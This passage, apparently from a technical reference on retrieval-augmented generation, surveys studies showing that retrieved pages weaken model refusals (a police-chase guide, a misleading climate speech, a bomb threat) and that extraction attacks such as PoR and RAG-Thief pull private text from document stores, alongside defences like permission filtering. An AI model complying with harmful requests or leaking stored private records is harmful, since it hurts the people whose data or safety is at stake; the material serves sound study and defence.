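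Without documents, Llama-3-8B refused to write a guide to escaping the police in a car chase. It wrote the guide when the retriever added passages to the prompt, including a history of car chases, a legal argument about police tactics and an account of Spitfire pilots in the Second World War. Only one of its tips came from the passages, and it made no sense, because the model recommended that the driver use GPS trackers, which the passage described as a police tool for following fleeing cars. Everything else came from what the model had learned in training, although the prompt allowed only the documents.

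Llama-3-8B does not usually ignore its documents and answer from memory. When the researchers paired harmless questions with random passages, it answered only 0.3% of the questions correctly. They suspect that relevant passages make a harmful question look acceptable, and that the model then draws on its own knowledge to give a helpful answer.

Another request was for a politician's speech that would mislead the public about an issue such as climate change. Some passages explained why people deny climate change and how to address it. Llama-3-8B turned the reasons for denial into arguments and wrote the speech, ending with a note that called it fictional. The researchers classed all five passages as safe, meaning that none of them answered the request, but a safe passage can still help with a harmful request. One quoted a French weather presenter who accused leading climatologists of misleading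 the world.

Testing a model without documents can also exaggerate a danger. The researchers searched for strings of text that made Llama-3-8B comply when added to a harmful question. Most of the strings that worked without documents failed when the prompt included retrieved passages. Strings tuned with the passages in place worked better, but adding one to the question changed which passages the retriever returned, and this weakened the attack. A team therefore has to test the whole system, because results for the model alone can overstate or understate the danger.

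### Documents with and without the answer

An and colleagues could not control what the retriever found. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed the retriever and chose the documents themselves. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions from Wikipedia articles that contained the answers, and tested five open models on 346 of them. Each model answered every question under four conditions:

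- with no documents
- with the article that contained the answer
- with articles on the same topic that did not contain the answer, usually three
- with random articles on harmless subjects such as gardening, usually three

An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three safety judges flagged it, because the judges often disagreed. All five models gave the most harmful answers when they had the article containing the answer. Answers were safest with random articles. On-topic articles made a clear difference only for Qwen-2.5-7B. Phi-4-14B became slightly more harmful with them but stayed very safe overall. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B were about as harmful as they were without documents, or less harmful.

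One question was about dispersing a chemical agent. Qwen refused to answer it without documents, but answered it directly when given the article that contained the answer. When given articles about a military mortar, it first wrote that they did not contain the details, then listed some considerations anyway. When given articles about braided rivers and ornamental plants, it also wrote that the information was missing, but added nothing else.

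Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured accuracy. For every question, they had a summary of the harmful answer in the article, and another model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked whether the response conveyed the summary's content. The table shows these accuracy rates, which were higher than the rates of harmful answers.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
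|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Some accurate responses did not count as harmful. Some of these described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and the safety judges let them pass, perhaps wrongly. Others gave the requested details but added that they were for educational purposes. Harmful responses can also be inaccurate. Qwen gave clearly more harmful answers with on-topic articles than with no documents, but its accuracy hardly changed. That fits the chemical case, where Qwen wrote its own advice, which need not match the article.

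Among five models given documents that contained the answer, those that did better on harmless questions conveyed harmful answers less often, with a correlation of −0.70. The researchers had expected the opposite. But with only five models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance almost one time in five. All five answered 82% to 92% of harmless questions correctly when they had the right document, so poor reading cannot explain their safety as it did for Gemma-7B.

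### Why "not in the documents" is not a refusal

One test question asked how a certain book describes causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, Phi-4-14B declined because the request was harmful, and suggested contacting the authorities about any safety concerns. With random articles, it declined because the articles were about gardening and did not mention the book. Both responses are safe, but the second is an abstention rather than a refusal, and its reason for declining would no longer apply if someone added an article about the book to the document store.

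The accuracy figures show that a model that abstains may still be willing to help. Ministral-3-8B conveyed the harmful answer in 0.9% of cases with random articles and in 90.7% with the right one. A team that tested it with a poor retriever would have rated it very safe, and a better retriever would then have made the system more dangerous.

To separate the two, Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a model sort the refusals by the reason given. Its labels matched those of human annotators about 85% of the time. When they differed, the humans usually thought the response was not a refusal, because it began by stating that the documents were missing but then gave an answer from general knowledge. An evaluator should therefore read past the first sentence of an apparent refusal. Repeating the question with a passage that contains the answer also helps, because the model can't then decline for lack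 of information.

### Pages that discourage the act

Some web pages on a harmful topic are written to prevent the harm. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether such pages make a model more careful, as one might expect, using a framework they call AgentReveal. They collected 1,405 real web pages for 320 harmful requests and rated each page's stance from 1 (opposes the act or steers away from it, for example with warnings) to 5 (supplies what the request asks for). The user's message contained the address of a page, as when someone pastes a link into a chat. Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

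| What the model had | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| An off-topic page, fetched by the model | 1.72 |
| A relevant page, fetched by the model | 2.66 |
| A relevant page that opposes the act, fetched by the model | 2.25 |
| A relevant page that supplies what was asked, fetched by the model | 2.91 |

The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with the request alone to 47.1% with a relevant page added. A quarter of the requests were for copyrighted text, which the models often recited from memory without any page. The difference is larger when these requests are excluded, with the mean score rising from roughly 1.4 to 2.5.

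The result for opposing pages is the most surprising, but it is less certain than it looks in the table. The rise was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. The models' 95% intervals centre on an average rise of about 0.26 points, well below the 0.45-point difference between the means. This may be because the two means cover different requests, since the researchers found an opposing page for only 281 of the 320.

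Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat without a retrieved page. After it fetched an emergency plan for fire wardens, which covered evacuation and how to record a threat, it wrote a complete threat in the first person, followed by a note that such threats are illegal. Llama-3.1-8B refused to add a false claim of genocide to an encyclopedia article, but added it after reading a fact-check that debunked the claim. It also invented citations, using reference numbers that were not on the page.

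Nawal and colleagues then looked for the source of the harmful text in cases where an opposing page had raised the score for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Almost 90% of the three-word sequences in these answers did not occur on the page. The answers were usually closer in wording to what the same model wrote without a page when its refusals were disabled. The police chase guide showed much the same pattern, since nearly everything in it came from the model's parametric knowledge.

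The effects on commercial models were mostly much smaller. The researchers tested six models through company services, and opposing pages raised the mean harm score by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rise was 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers excluded requests for copyrighted text from these figures because opposing pages for those requests usually discuss enforcement instead of the requested work. On those requests, an opposing page lowered the harm score of four of the models by 1.75 to 3.38 points. The exclusion makes some sense, but including the requests would probably have turned the rise for Gemini 2.0 Flash into a fall. Companies have since released newer versions of nearly all of these models, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

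### Fetching and answering in one step

In the main test, a single message told the model to open a page and then use it to carry out the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues compared this with a two-step version, in which the user first asked only for the page and made the harmful request in the next message. The model, the tool and the page were the same, but the mean score fell from 2.66 to 2.44, with declines in seven of the eight models. When the researchers pasted the page into the prompt, so the model fetched nothing, the mean was 2.47.

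They call the difference commitment bias. In their view, a model that has already fetched a page for a harmful request is less likely to refuse the rest of it. Part of the difference comes simply from having an earlier exchange in the conversation. Putting an unrelated harmless exchange before the one-step request lowered the score by 0.10, about a third of the drop from the two-step version in the same test. The instructions also told the models to fetch the page before giving any response, which discouraged an immediate refusal.

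Separating the steps removed only about a quarter of the increase over the score for the request alone. It also didn't work reliably across the commercial models. With two steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.26 points lower, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.31 lower, and three others scored at most 0.08 lower, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.37 higher.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies conflict on whether a relevant document that doesn't contain the harmful answer makes a model less safe. An and colleagues found that it did for most of their models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear effect in one of five models. Nawal and colleagues found an effect in most of the models they tested, even when the document opposed the harmful act.

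The choice of models explains some of this. Four of the eight open models in the web-page experiment came from the Qwen2.5 family, which also includes the one model that reacted clearly to on-topic Wikipedia articles. The closest match to those articles is a page at stance 2, which discusses the topic without supplying what was asked. Such pages raised the mean score of the four Qwen models by about 1.3 points and that of the other four by about 0.6. Three models appear in both experiments:

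| Model | On-topic Wikipedia articles | Web score, request alone | Web score, page at stance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Clearly more harmful | 1.97 | 3.62 |
| Gemma-3-12B | About the same or safer | 2.02 | 2.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About the same or safer | 1.76 | 2.15 |

Qwen stood out in both experiments. But web pages also made Gemma and Llama somewhat more harmful, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation.

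The kind of request probably matters as well. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to produce harmful content and asked for specific facts from specific articles. A model that doesn't have the fact can only guess or abstain. The other two experiments included requests to write something, such as a speech, a guide or a threat, which a model can do from general knowledge once it stops refusing. All four cases described above from those experiments were writing tasks.

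The experiments also differ in how strictly they define a harmless document. For the on-topic condition, Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept a question only if a model judged that its articles did not contain even a partial answer. An and colleagues required each passage to get past two judges looking for harmful answers, a test that a passage with a few useful details could pass more easily.

The prompts also differed. The web-page prompt asked for a response based on the page, while the Wikipedia prompts told models to use only the documents. The stricter wording gives a model an easy reason to abstain when the answer is missing, but both Wikipedia experiments used it, so it can't explain why their results differ. Measuring the effect of each difference would require giving the same models both kinds of request with the same documents.

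### Why relevant text weakens refusals

One explanation is that safety training mostly uses questions without documents. An and colleagues suggest that the model treats a request to answer from passages as a summarising task, which its safety training did not cover. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues similarly propose in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) that retrieved text may shift the model from judging a request to gathering information for it, and that instructions to search and answer may outweigh instructions to be safe.

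Yu and colleagues tested five small or inexpensive models with Wikipedia search and with web search. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and as few as 55% with the web. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell less, from 96% to between 85% and 89%. In a separate test with Llama-3.2-3B, a single retrieved document caused most of the drop. Further searches with ten documents each added little to it, and a version that found the right documents far more often was no less safe.

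They conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text changes the model's behaviour. Their experiments varied the amount of text and the quality of the search, but did not include deliberately irrelevant documents. The two studies that included such documents found no rise in harm. The web-page experiment used the same instructions and fetching step for off-topic and relevant pages, and the mean score with an off-topic page was slightly lower than with the request alone. So neither a longer prompt nor the summarising task is enough by itself to weaken refusals.

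Nawal and colleagues propose that a page on a harmful topic makes the model's own knowledge of that topic easier to bring out, whatever position the page takes. To test this, they measured how likely two models were to begin their answer with a word typical of refusals:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 83% | 92% |
| Page that opposes the act | 18% | 30% |
| The same page with the harmful terms replaced | 65% | 81% |
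| Off-topic page | 77% | 79% |

Replacing the page's harmful terms while keeping its warnings and sentence structure restored most of the refusals. This is good evidence that the topic matters more than the format. But it comes from only two models of one family, and the requests were chosen because an opposing page had already made the answer worse, so the typical drop in refusals is probably smaller. The first word is also an imperfect sign of refusal, since a model can begin with an apology and then comply.

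The explanations can all be partly right. A relevant page may lead the model to recall harmful knowledge, while the instruction to answer from the page makes the model more likely to use that knowledge.

### Filters, prompts and training

Retrieval is useful because it supplies relevant pages, so a system can't avoid the problem by withholding them. Filtering the pages also achieves little. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a newer version of the judge in the Wikipedia experiment, on their web pages, and it flagged only 39.4% of those that directly supplied what the request asked for. When the model received a summary instead of the full page, the mean score was still 0.58 points higher than with the request alone. When it received only the chunks that best matched the harmful request, the mean score was 0.88 points higher, no better than with the full page. This is unsurprising, since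 those chunks were chosen for their relevance to the request.

Llama Guard 3 did better when it checked the request together with the page, catching 86.1% of the harmful pairs and flagging none of 488 harmless ones. But when the researchers replaced each harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page, it caught only 35.0%. The filter was reacting mainly to the request, so a user who hides the purpose of a question can often get past it.

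Filtering the finished answer left the least harm. After filtering, 5.1% of answers with a fetched page still scored 3 or more, compared with 3.6% of those without one. The filter's false alarm rate was 21% to 25%. It received every answer together with a harmful request, so this rate doesn't show how often it would block answers to ordinary employees.

Safety instructions help some systems more than others. Yu and colleagues told the models to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before searching and to check the answer afterwards. On the same harmful prompts, this raised the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B with Wikipedia from 86% to 97%, close to the 98% it reached without retrieval. With one of the two web agents, the refusal rate stayed at about 87%.

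Another option is to train the model on harmful requests while it has the search tool. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues did this with two small Qwen models in *SafeSearch* (2025). For ordinary questions, they rewarded correct answers, as in Search-R1, the search agent described earlier. For harmful requests, they penalised unsafe answers and rewarded safe ones, giving a larger reward if the answer was also helpful, for example by explaining the law. They also gave a small reward for each safe search query and a larger penalty for each unsafe one. The table shows the share of harmful answers from Qwen-2.5-7B on 313 harmful requests.

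| Version of Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 14.3% |
| Always retrieves documents | 51.0% |
| Decides when to search | 27.3% |
| Decides when to search, trained only for correct answers | 36.3% |
| The same, with unsafe queries blocked | 31.1% |
| The same, with unsafe documents removed | 35.2% |
| Trained for correct and safe answers | 0.2% |

Training only for correct answers made the agent more harmful, and the filters barely reduced the harm. Training for safety as well removed almost all of it, while accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 54.9%. The safer agent also searched on only 4.9% of these requests instead of 68.6%, so it probably avoided some harm by not retrieving the relevant text.

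The smaller, three-billion-parameter model improved less. Its rate fell from 63.5% to 15.0% on the same requests, and from 88.6% to 48.9% on requests disguised with tricks such as role play. Zhan and colleagues appear to have used the same model judge for the training rewards and the final scores, so the agents may have learned some of what that judge scores highly. The agents also searched only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the open web has far more pages with directly harmful instructions.

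For the shop's handbook, it makes sense to check the request first. Llama-3-8B refused almost every harmful question when it had no documents, so a system could show the model the question alone and retrieve nothing if it refuses on grounds of harm. The system would have to ignore responses that only say the model doesn't know the answer, because a model without the handbook can't know the refund deadline. It would still need to filter the finished answer for questions whose purpose isn't obvious, such as a request to list the signs of an altered receipt.

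## Private documents shown to the wrong reader

Whether an answer is a leak depends on who reads it. Suppose the shop's document store also holds notes on customer disputes, including this one: "Dana Reyes, refund refused 3 May, receipt altered." A manager who asks why Reyes got no money back should see the note, but a new cashier who asks for examples of refused refunds should not. The system could give both the same accurate answer with the same correct citation.

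The cashier might see the note because someone shared the folder too widely, because a safeguard failed, or because the cashier kept questioning the system to extract what it stores. Instructions hidden in fetched text can also cause leaks, as in the attacks described in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), but those attacks fall under planted documents.

### Permission that nobody meant to give

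Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and files. According to Microsoft, it shows users only data they already have permission to view.

In many companies, Copilot can reach far more than anyone intended. In the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) blames sites shared with the whole company, public links and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. Links that work for everyone in the company automatically make a file available to Copilot (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks organisations face when they introduce Copilot.

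These permissions did less damage when people had to look for files by hand. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John that the designers of permission systems assumed the effort of searching would deter curious employees, but AI agents don't get tired or frustrated. Retrieval can also show private files to employees who aren't looking for them. In the comic sketch that prompted the article, an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter. It finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan for the end of her job in February. She didn't know the file existed, but Copilot found it because a retriever ranks files by relevance to the question.

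The sketch is fiction, but Bargury reports many real cases in which agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells products for policing agents, so it gains from concern about them. CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, has a similar interest. It surveyed security leaders and found that two-thirds of the organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it would expose confidential data, according to Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*. Those fears may be well founded, but the survey didn't count actual leaks.

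Correcting the permissions is the lasting remedy, but it takes time in a company with years of old links. Meanwhile, administrators can hide a risky site from Copilot and company-wide search. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* explains that this leaves the permissions unchanged, so anyone with access can still open the files. Copilot can still find files that the user owns or has recently used. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the setting may take over a week to take full effect, and hiding too many sites makes Copilot's answers less complete. Microsoft has announced that content from hidden sites will stop appearing in Copilot and Microsoft 365 search after a future change. It also offers a stricter control that limits a site to a chosen set of users, whatever the existing permissions allow.

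Oversharing is hard to detect from answers because every ordinary check succeeds. The answer follows from the passages, the citation is correct, and the user has permission to read the file. Finding the problem requires knowing who was meant to read the file. One practical test is to create an account with a new employee's permissions and use it to ask about salaries, dismissals and customer disputes.

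### A safeguard that failed

Companies can also label emails and files as confidential and set a rule that excludes them from Copilot, even for users who are allowed to read them. In early 2026 this rule stopped working for some emails. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces the events. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. In a notice on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a code error that let Copilot Chat use labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix across its servers. According to TechInformed, public copies of the notices don't include the number of organisations or emails affected.

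Microsoft said the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. The emails were in users' own folders, so the error itself was not a leak by the definition used in this reference. It was still a serious failure, because companies had decided that Copilot should not process these emails at all. For nearly three weeks after the first reports, some of those companies had protection that appeared to be in place but did not work.

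A simple test could have exposed the error. Office 365 for IT Pros describes one run after the fix. The writer sent a message labelled confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because it was sensitive. A company could run the same test in every folder and repeat it after each software update.

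The rule worked in that test, but the reply still confirmed that a message about Project Bunny existed. That did no harm, since the person asking had written the message. But if a shop employee asked about plans to close the Leeds branch, a similar refusal would confirm that a message about the plans existed, which is most of what they wanted to know.

### Why to filter before the search

An operator can try to keep the dispute note from the cashier by telling the generator not to reveal it, or by excluding it from the cashier's search results. In the formula from the first section, r = G(i + D_k + q), the first method leaves the note in the passages D_k and adds an instruction to i to keep it secret. Keeping the note secret then depends on the model following that instruction every time someone asks about the note in the question q.

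Even a very reliable model gives weak protection against a persistent user. If it keeps the secret 99% of the time, and each of 200 attempts is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

```
1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87
```

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists one wording may resist similar ones, but a user can learn from each failure and change the question.

With the second method, the software checks the cashier's permissions first and ranks only the chunks the cashier may read. The note never enters the prompt, so no question can make the model quote, summarise or hint at it. The cashier also gets the same "I cannot find this" reply whether or not the note exists, which avoids the problem in the Project Bunny test.

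If the software ranks all chunks and then deletes the forbidden ones, the prompt is just as safe as if it had deleted them first, but the top five chunks might all be dispute notes. The cashier would then get no answer, even if the sixth chunk was a public page explaining when the shop refuses refunds.

A permission filter works only if every chunk carries the permissions of its document and the index keeps up with changes. A manager who moves to another job should lose access in the search at the same time as in the folder. If the system stores a model's summary of several documents, the summary needs the strictest permissions of any of them. The filter can't correct for documents that were shared too widely, because it enforces their existing permissions.

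### How much a user can draw out

Permission filtering doesn't help when a clinic's public chatbot answers everyone from the same records of past consultations. The clinic wants the records to improve the chatbot's advice without letting anyone read them.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, tested this kind of system with a store of 200,000 dialogues between doctors and patients. The system fetched two passages for each question, and the researchers sent 250 questions designed to make it repeat them. With GPT-3.5 as the generator, 115 questions produced an answer that copied at least 20 consecutive tokens from the store. When the questions targeted particular diseases, the number rose to 183. When asked similar questions, a system using Llama-2-13B and a store of 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron revealed up to 256 pieces of personal information, such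 as phone numbers.

An attack of this kind has to get the retriever to fetch the private text and the generator to repeat it. The leak can therefore be split into two shares:

```
share exposed = share of the store reached · share of the reached text repeated
```

Suppose a series of questions reaches 300 of the shop's 500 chunks (60%), and the answers repeat 210 of those (70%). That exposes 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the chunks. If a better defence halved either share, exposure would fall to 21%. Measuring the two shares separately shows whether the protection comes from limiting what is retrieved or what is repeated. A document store may seem safe only because the questions reached few of its chunks, and better questions would reveal much more.

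*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured both parts for six published attacks, using 14 models and four text stores (scientific, medical, financial and Enron emails). It tested six of the models on all four stores and used 200 questions per attack. It counted a question as causing a leak if the answer contained, in the same order, more than half the words of a fetched chunk.

Their measure of reach is the number of different chunks fetched, divided by the most that 200 questions could fetch, so a high score can represent a small share of the store. If a system fetches five chunks per question, the maximum is 1,000, and a score of 88% would mean 880 chunks. That is under 1% of a store with 100,000 chunks. Even a small share can matter a great deal, since each chunk may be one patient's record.

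The table shows the results of an attack called Pirates of the RAG (PoR) on the Enron emails and compares its leakage with that of another attack, RAG-Thief. The leakage figures are shares of the same maximum.

| Model | Reach, PoR | Questions that caused a leak, PoR | Product of the two | Measured leakage, PoR | Measured leakage, RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4% | 100% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 44.4% |
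| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 99.0% | 84.8% | 83.2% | 3.3% |
| o4-mini | 84.9% | 88.4% | 75.1% | 73.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 87.5% | 77.7% | 70.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.2% | 58.5% | 47.5% | 46.2% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 64.4% |

Multiplying the two parts gives a figure close to the measured leakage for most models, which supports treating them as roughly independent. Reach varies little between models because it depends mainly on the retriever. Most of the difference in leakage between models comes from how readily each one repeats what it was given.

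Tested with PoR alone, DeepSeek-V3 would have seemed by far the safest model, with 6.8% leakage, but RAG-Thief raised that to 64.4%, just below the worst result for Qwen3-235B. Testing with RAG-Thief alone would have favoured GPT-5.1, which had 83.2% leakage under PoR. Under the most successful of the six attacks on each model, leakage ranged from 64% to 88%, so no model in the table protected the emails well. Companies have since released newer models, but testing with several attacks is still necessary.

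Zhang, Dong and colleagues also found that models which follow instructions better tend to leak more. Across the 13 models in that comparison, scores on a standard test of instruction-following had a correlation of 0.58 with the rate of leaks, which accounts for only about a third of the variation. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, found a similar pattern with older models. When the attack openly asked for the text, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini repeated more of their passages than two open models with seven and eight billion parameters.

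### Faithfulness and leakage

Faithfulness can conflict with privacy too. Zhang, Dong and colleagues ran six models in four versions of a RAG module, starting with a plain retriever and then adding a reranker, a question rewriter and a summariser. Versions with more faithful answers generally leaked more under attack. The correlation was 0.83 for the financial store, 0.57 for the scientific one and 0.51 for the medical one.

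The summariser probably explains part of this. It condenses the passages before the generator receives them, which cuts leakage but also removes details the generator needs for a faithful answer. The question rewriter helped badly written questions reach more of the store, whether they came from ordinary users or attackers. The reranker made little difference.

Despite these correlations, a company can give answers that are both faithful and private if the module fetches only text that the reader is allowed to see. A faithful answer can then repeat all of that text without leaking anything. The clinic does face a conflict between faithfulness and privacy, because its chatbot has to use records that its readers should not see. Its safest course is to replace the records with general advice written from them, after checking that the advice doesn't identify any patient.

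### Defences against extraction

Qi and colleagues compared how four defences performed against six attacks. Four of the attacks also appear in LeakDojo or closely resemble attacks there. The stores held medical consultations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and descriptions of Pokémon.

| Defence | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Question filter | A model rejects questions that seem meant to extract text. | It passes questions that look ordinary. |
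| Similarity threshold | The retriever drops chunks that match the question poorly. | Strict settings also remove chunks that ordinary users need. |
| Secrecy instruction | The prompt tells the generator not to reveal private text. | Ordinary-looking questions seldom trigger it. |
| Summary instruction | The prompt tells the generator to summarise instead of quoting. | A summary can still contain the private facts. |

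The similarity threshold gave the strongest protection overall. Many attack questions are strings of text that no person would write, and they match every stored document poorly. A moderate threshold of 0.3 removed much of what the retriever returned for these questions but had less effect on attacks in natural language. Thresholds of 0.5 and above stopped nearly all the attacks but also made the retriever miss many relevant documents.

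The benchmark's retrieval score divides the number of different documents fetched by the total number fetched, including repeats. A threshold that removes many repeats can therefore raise the score even when the attacker reaches fewer documents. For IKEA, an attack that asks ordinary-looking questions, the score rose from 24.5% to 31.3% with the threshold in place, but this does not necessarily mean that the defence helped the attacker.

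The summary instruction worked better on some document stores than on others. For one attack, it cut the word overlap between answers and passages from 100% to 4% on a Vietnamese medical store, but only from 61% to 36% on a Chinese one. The stores differed in content as well as language, so language may not explain the gap. A team should test a defence on its own documents.

Attackers can also adapt to defences. On the financial store with DeepSeek-V3, a question filter cut leakage from the six attacks in LeakDojo to 2% or less. Zhang, Dong and colleagues then disguised the purpose of the questions, and leakage rose to as much as 59.6% with the filter still running. Without any defence, the most successful attack had reached 57.5%. A second filter, which blocked answers that copied too much from the passages, still let through up to 30%. Results against known attacks therefore poorly predict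 how well a defence will work against someone who has studied it.

Qi and colleagues conclude that no single defence gives complete protection. *SoK* (2026), Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues' review of 72 papers, found a gap between proposed and mature defences. It also found that few papers state exactly what form of leakage they guard against, which makes it hard for an operator to choose a suitable defence.

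### When a paraphrase still discloses

Most of these figures depend on matching words, so they can miss private facts that the system paraphrases. Suppose the system tells the cashier, "Ms Reyes didn't get her money back in early May because someone had changed the proof of purchase." The answer shares almost no words with the stored note, yet it discloses everything in it. Word matching can also count harmless text as a leak, such as a 30-word greeting copied from the top of an email.

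Qi and colleagues therefore measured both shared words and similarity of meaning. The answers to IKEA's questions had only 0.2% word overlap with their passages on the Chinese medical store and 2.0% on the Vietnamese one, although the questions reached private documents. An evaluator who used only the word measure would have rated these answers as almost perfectly safe.

Similarity of meaning also has a weakness, because it compares whole texts and a leak may be a single detail. "A customer was refused a refund over an altered receipt" is close in meaning to the note about Reyes but names nobody. Changing "a customer" to "Reyes" would turn this harmless example into a leak but barely alter the score. A person therefore has to judge what the reader could learn about a specific individual.

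Mixing private facts with general text doesn't hide them well either. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders with no access to the store can tell which sentences of an answer came from it. The paper reports over 90% accuracy for stores on one subject and 80% for stores on several.

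### Confirming that a document is in the store

A system can leak private information without revealing any stored text. In membership inference, someone works out from the system's answers whether a particular document is in its store. This is possible because a system usually answers questions about a document's details more accurately when it can fetch the document. If the store holds letters from people who asked a debt charity for help, proof that a letter is there reveals that its author had money problems.

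Chen and colleagues consider these attacks impractical for private stores because the attacker needs an exact copy of the document. That rules out most strangers, but a former employee may have kept a copy of a complaint, and the person who received a letter has the original. The method also has legitimate uses, such as letting a publisher check whether a company has put its book in a document store.

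A guess that a document is in the store is also weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests when few of the candidates are stored. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time, both for documents in the store and for those that are not, and someone tries it on 1,000 letters, of which 10 are stored. It correctly flags 9 of the 10 but also flags 99 of the other 990, so only 9 of the 108 flagged letters, or about 8%, are in the store. The same test would be far more convincing for a single letter that the attacker already had good reason to think was stored.

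Word-matching filters don't detect this kind of leak, because the answer may be a plain "yes" or a slightly more precise date. Permission filtering prevents it for readers who aren't allowed to see the document, since the system answers them as if the document did not exist.

### Less leakage from training data

Retrieval may also protect some private text. Language models memorise parts of their training data, including people's contact details, and can repeat them. Zeng and colleagues tried to extract such data from the same model with and without retrieved passages. The model output substantially less of it with the passages, which protected the data better than adding random noise or telling the model to keep it private.

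The result is plausible, since a model that uses the passages in its prompt may rely less on what it learned in training. But it may not hold for every request. In the experiments on harmful questions, relevant passages sometimes led a model to reveal knowledge from training that it had withheld without them. LeakDojo and the benchmark by Qi and colleagues measured leaks only from the document store, so they don't show whether retrieval also reduces leaks of training data in newer models.

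Even if they do, only the people whose details were in the training data become safer, while those whose records are in the store face a new risk. A company can avoid much of that risk by choosing what to store and who may search it, but it usually can't remove anything from a model's training data.

### What to look for in the trace

An evaluator can judge from the saved trace of a run whether an answer is supported, but to find leaks, they also need to know who asked and what that person was allowed to see at the time. Permissions change, so the system has to save them with the trace. For example, today's settings may block the cashier from reading the dispute notes, even though last month's settings let everyone read them.

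Suppose an answer states that Reyes was refused a refund over an altered receipt. The records could support quite different conclusions:

| What the records show | What happened | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| A manager asked, and managers may read the dispute notes. | There was no leak. | Nothing |
| A cashier asked, and an old setting shared the folder with all staff. | Someone overshared the folder. | The folder's permissions |
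| A cashier asked and had no access, but the note was in the prompt. | The permission filter failed or used an outdated index. | The filter or the index |
| A cashier asked, and the note was not in the prompt. | The model made up the claim, or the information came from somewhere else. | It depends on where the claim came from |

In the last case, the evaluator should check the earlier messages, because the cashier may have typed in the information. If nothing in the prompt supports the claim, the system may have invented an accusation against a real customer. That would be a hallucination rather than a leak, but it could hurt her just as much.

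Traces that look harmless individually can also reveal private information when combined. One answer might reveal that the shop refused a refund on 3 May, another that the customer had bought a coat, and a third that only one coat buyer complained that week. From these, a colleague who served Reyes could work out that Reyes was the customer. The evaluator therefore has to group the traces by user and read them in order, which also makes it easier to notice someone who asks 200 unusual questions in an afternoon.

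The traces contain every private passage the system fetched, so they would expose the dispute notes to an evaluator who isn't allowed to read them. Someone who already has access to the notes should label those cases, or remove the names before passing the cases to anyone else.

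## Documents planted by an attacker

Permission filters control who can read a document store, but not who can write to it. Anyone who can put text where the retriever searches can change the model's input without altering the model or the user's question. In the formula r = G(i + D_k + q), the operator writes the instruction i and the employee writes the question q, but the passages D_k may come from people neither of them knows.

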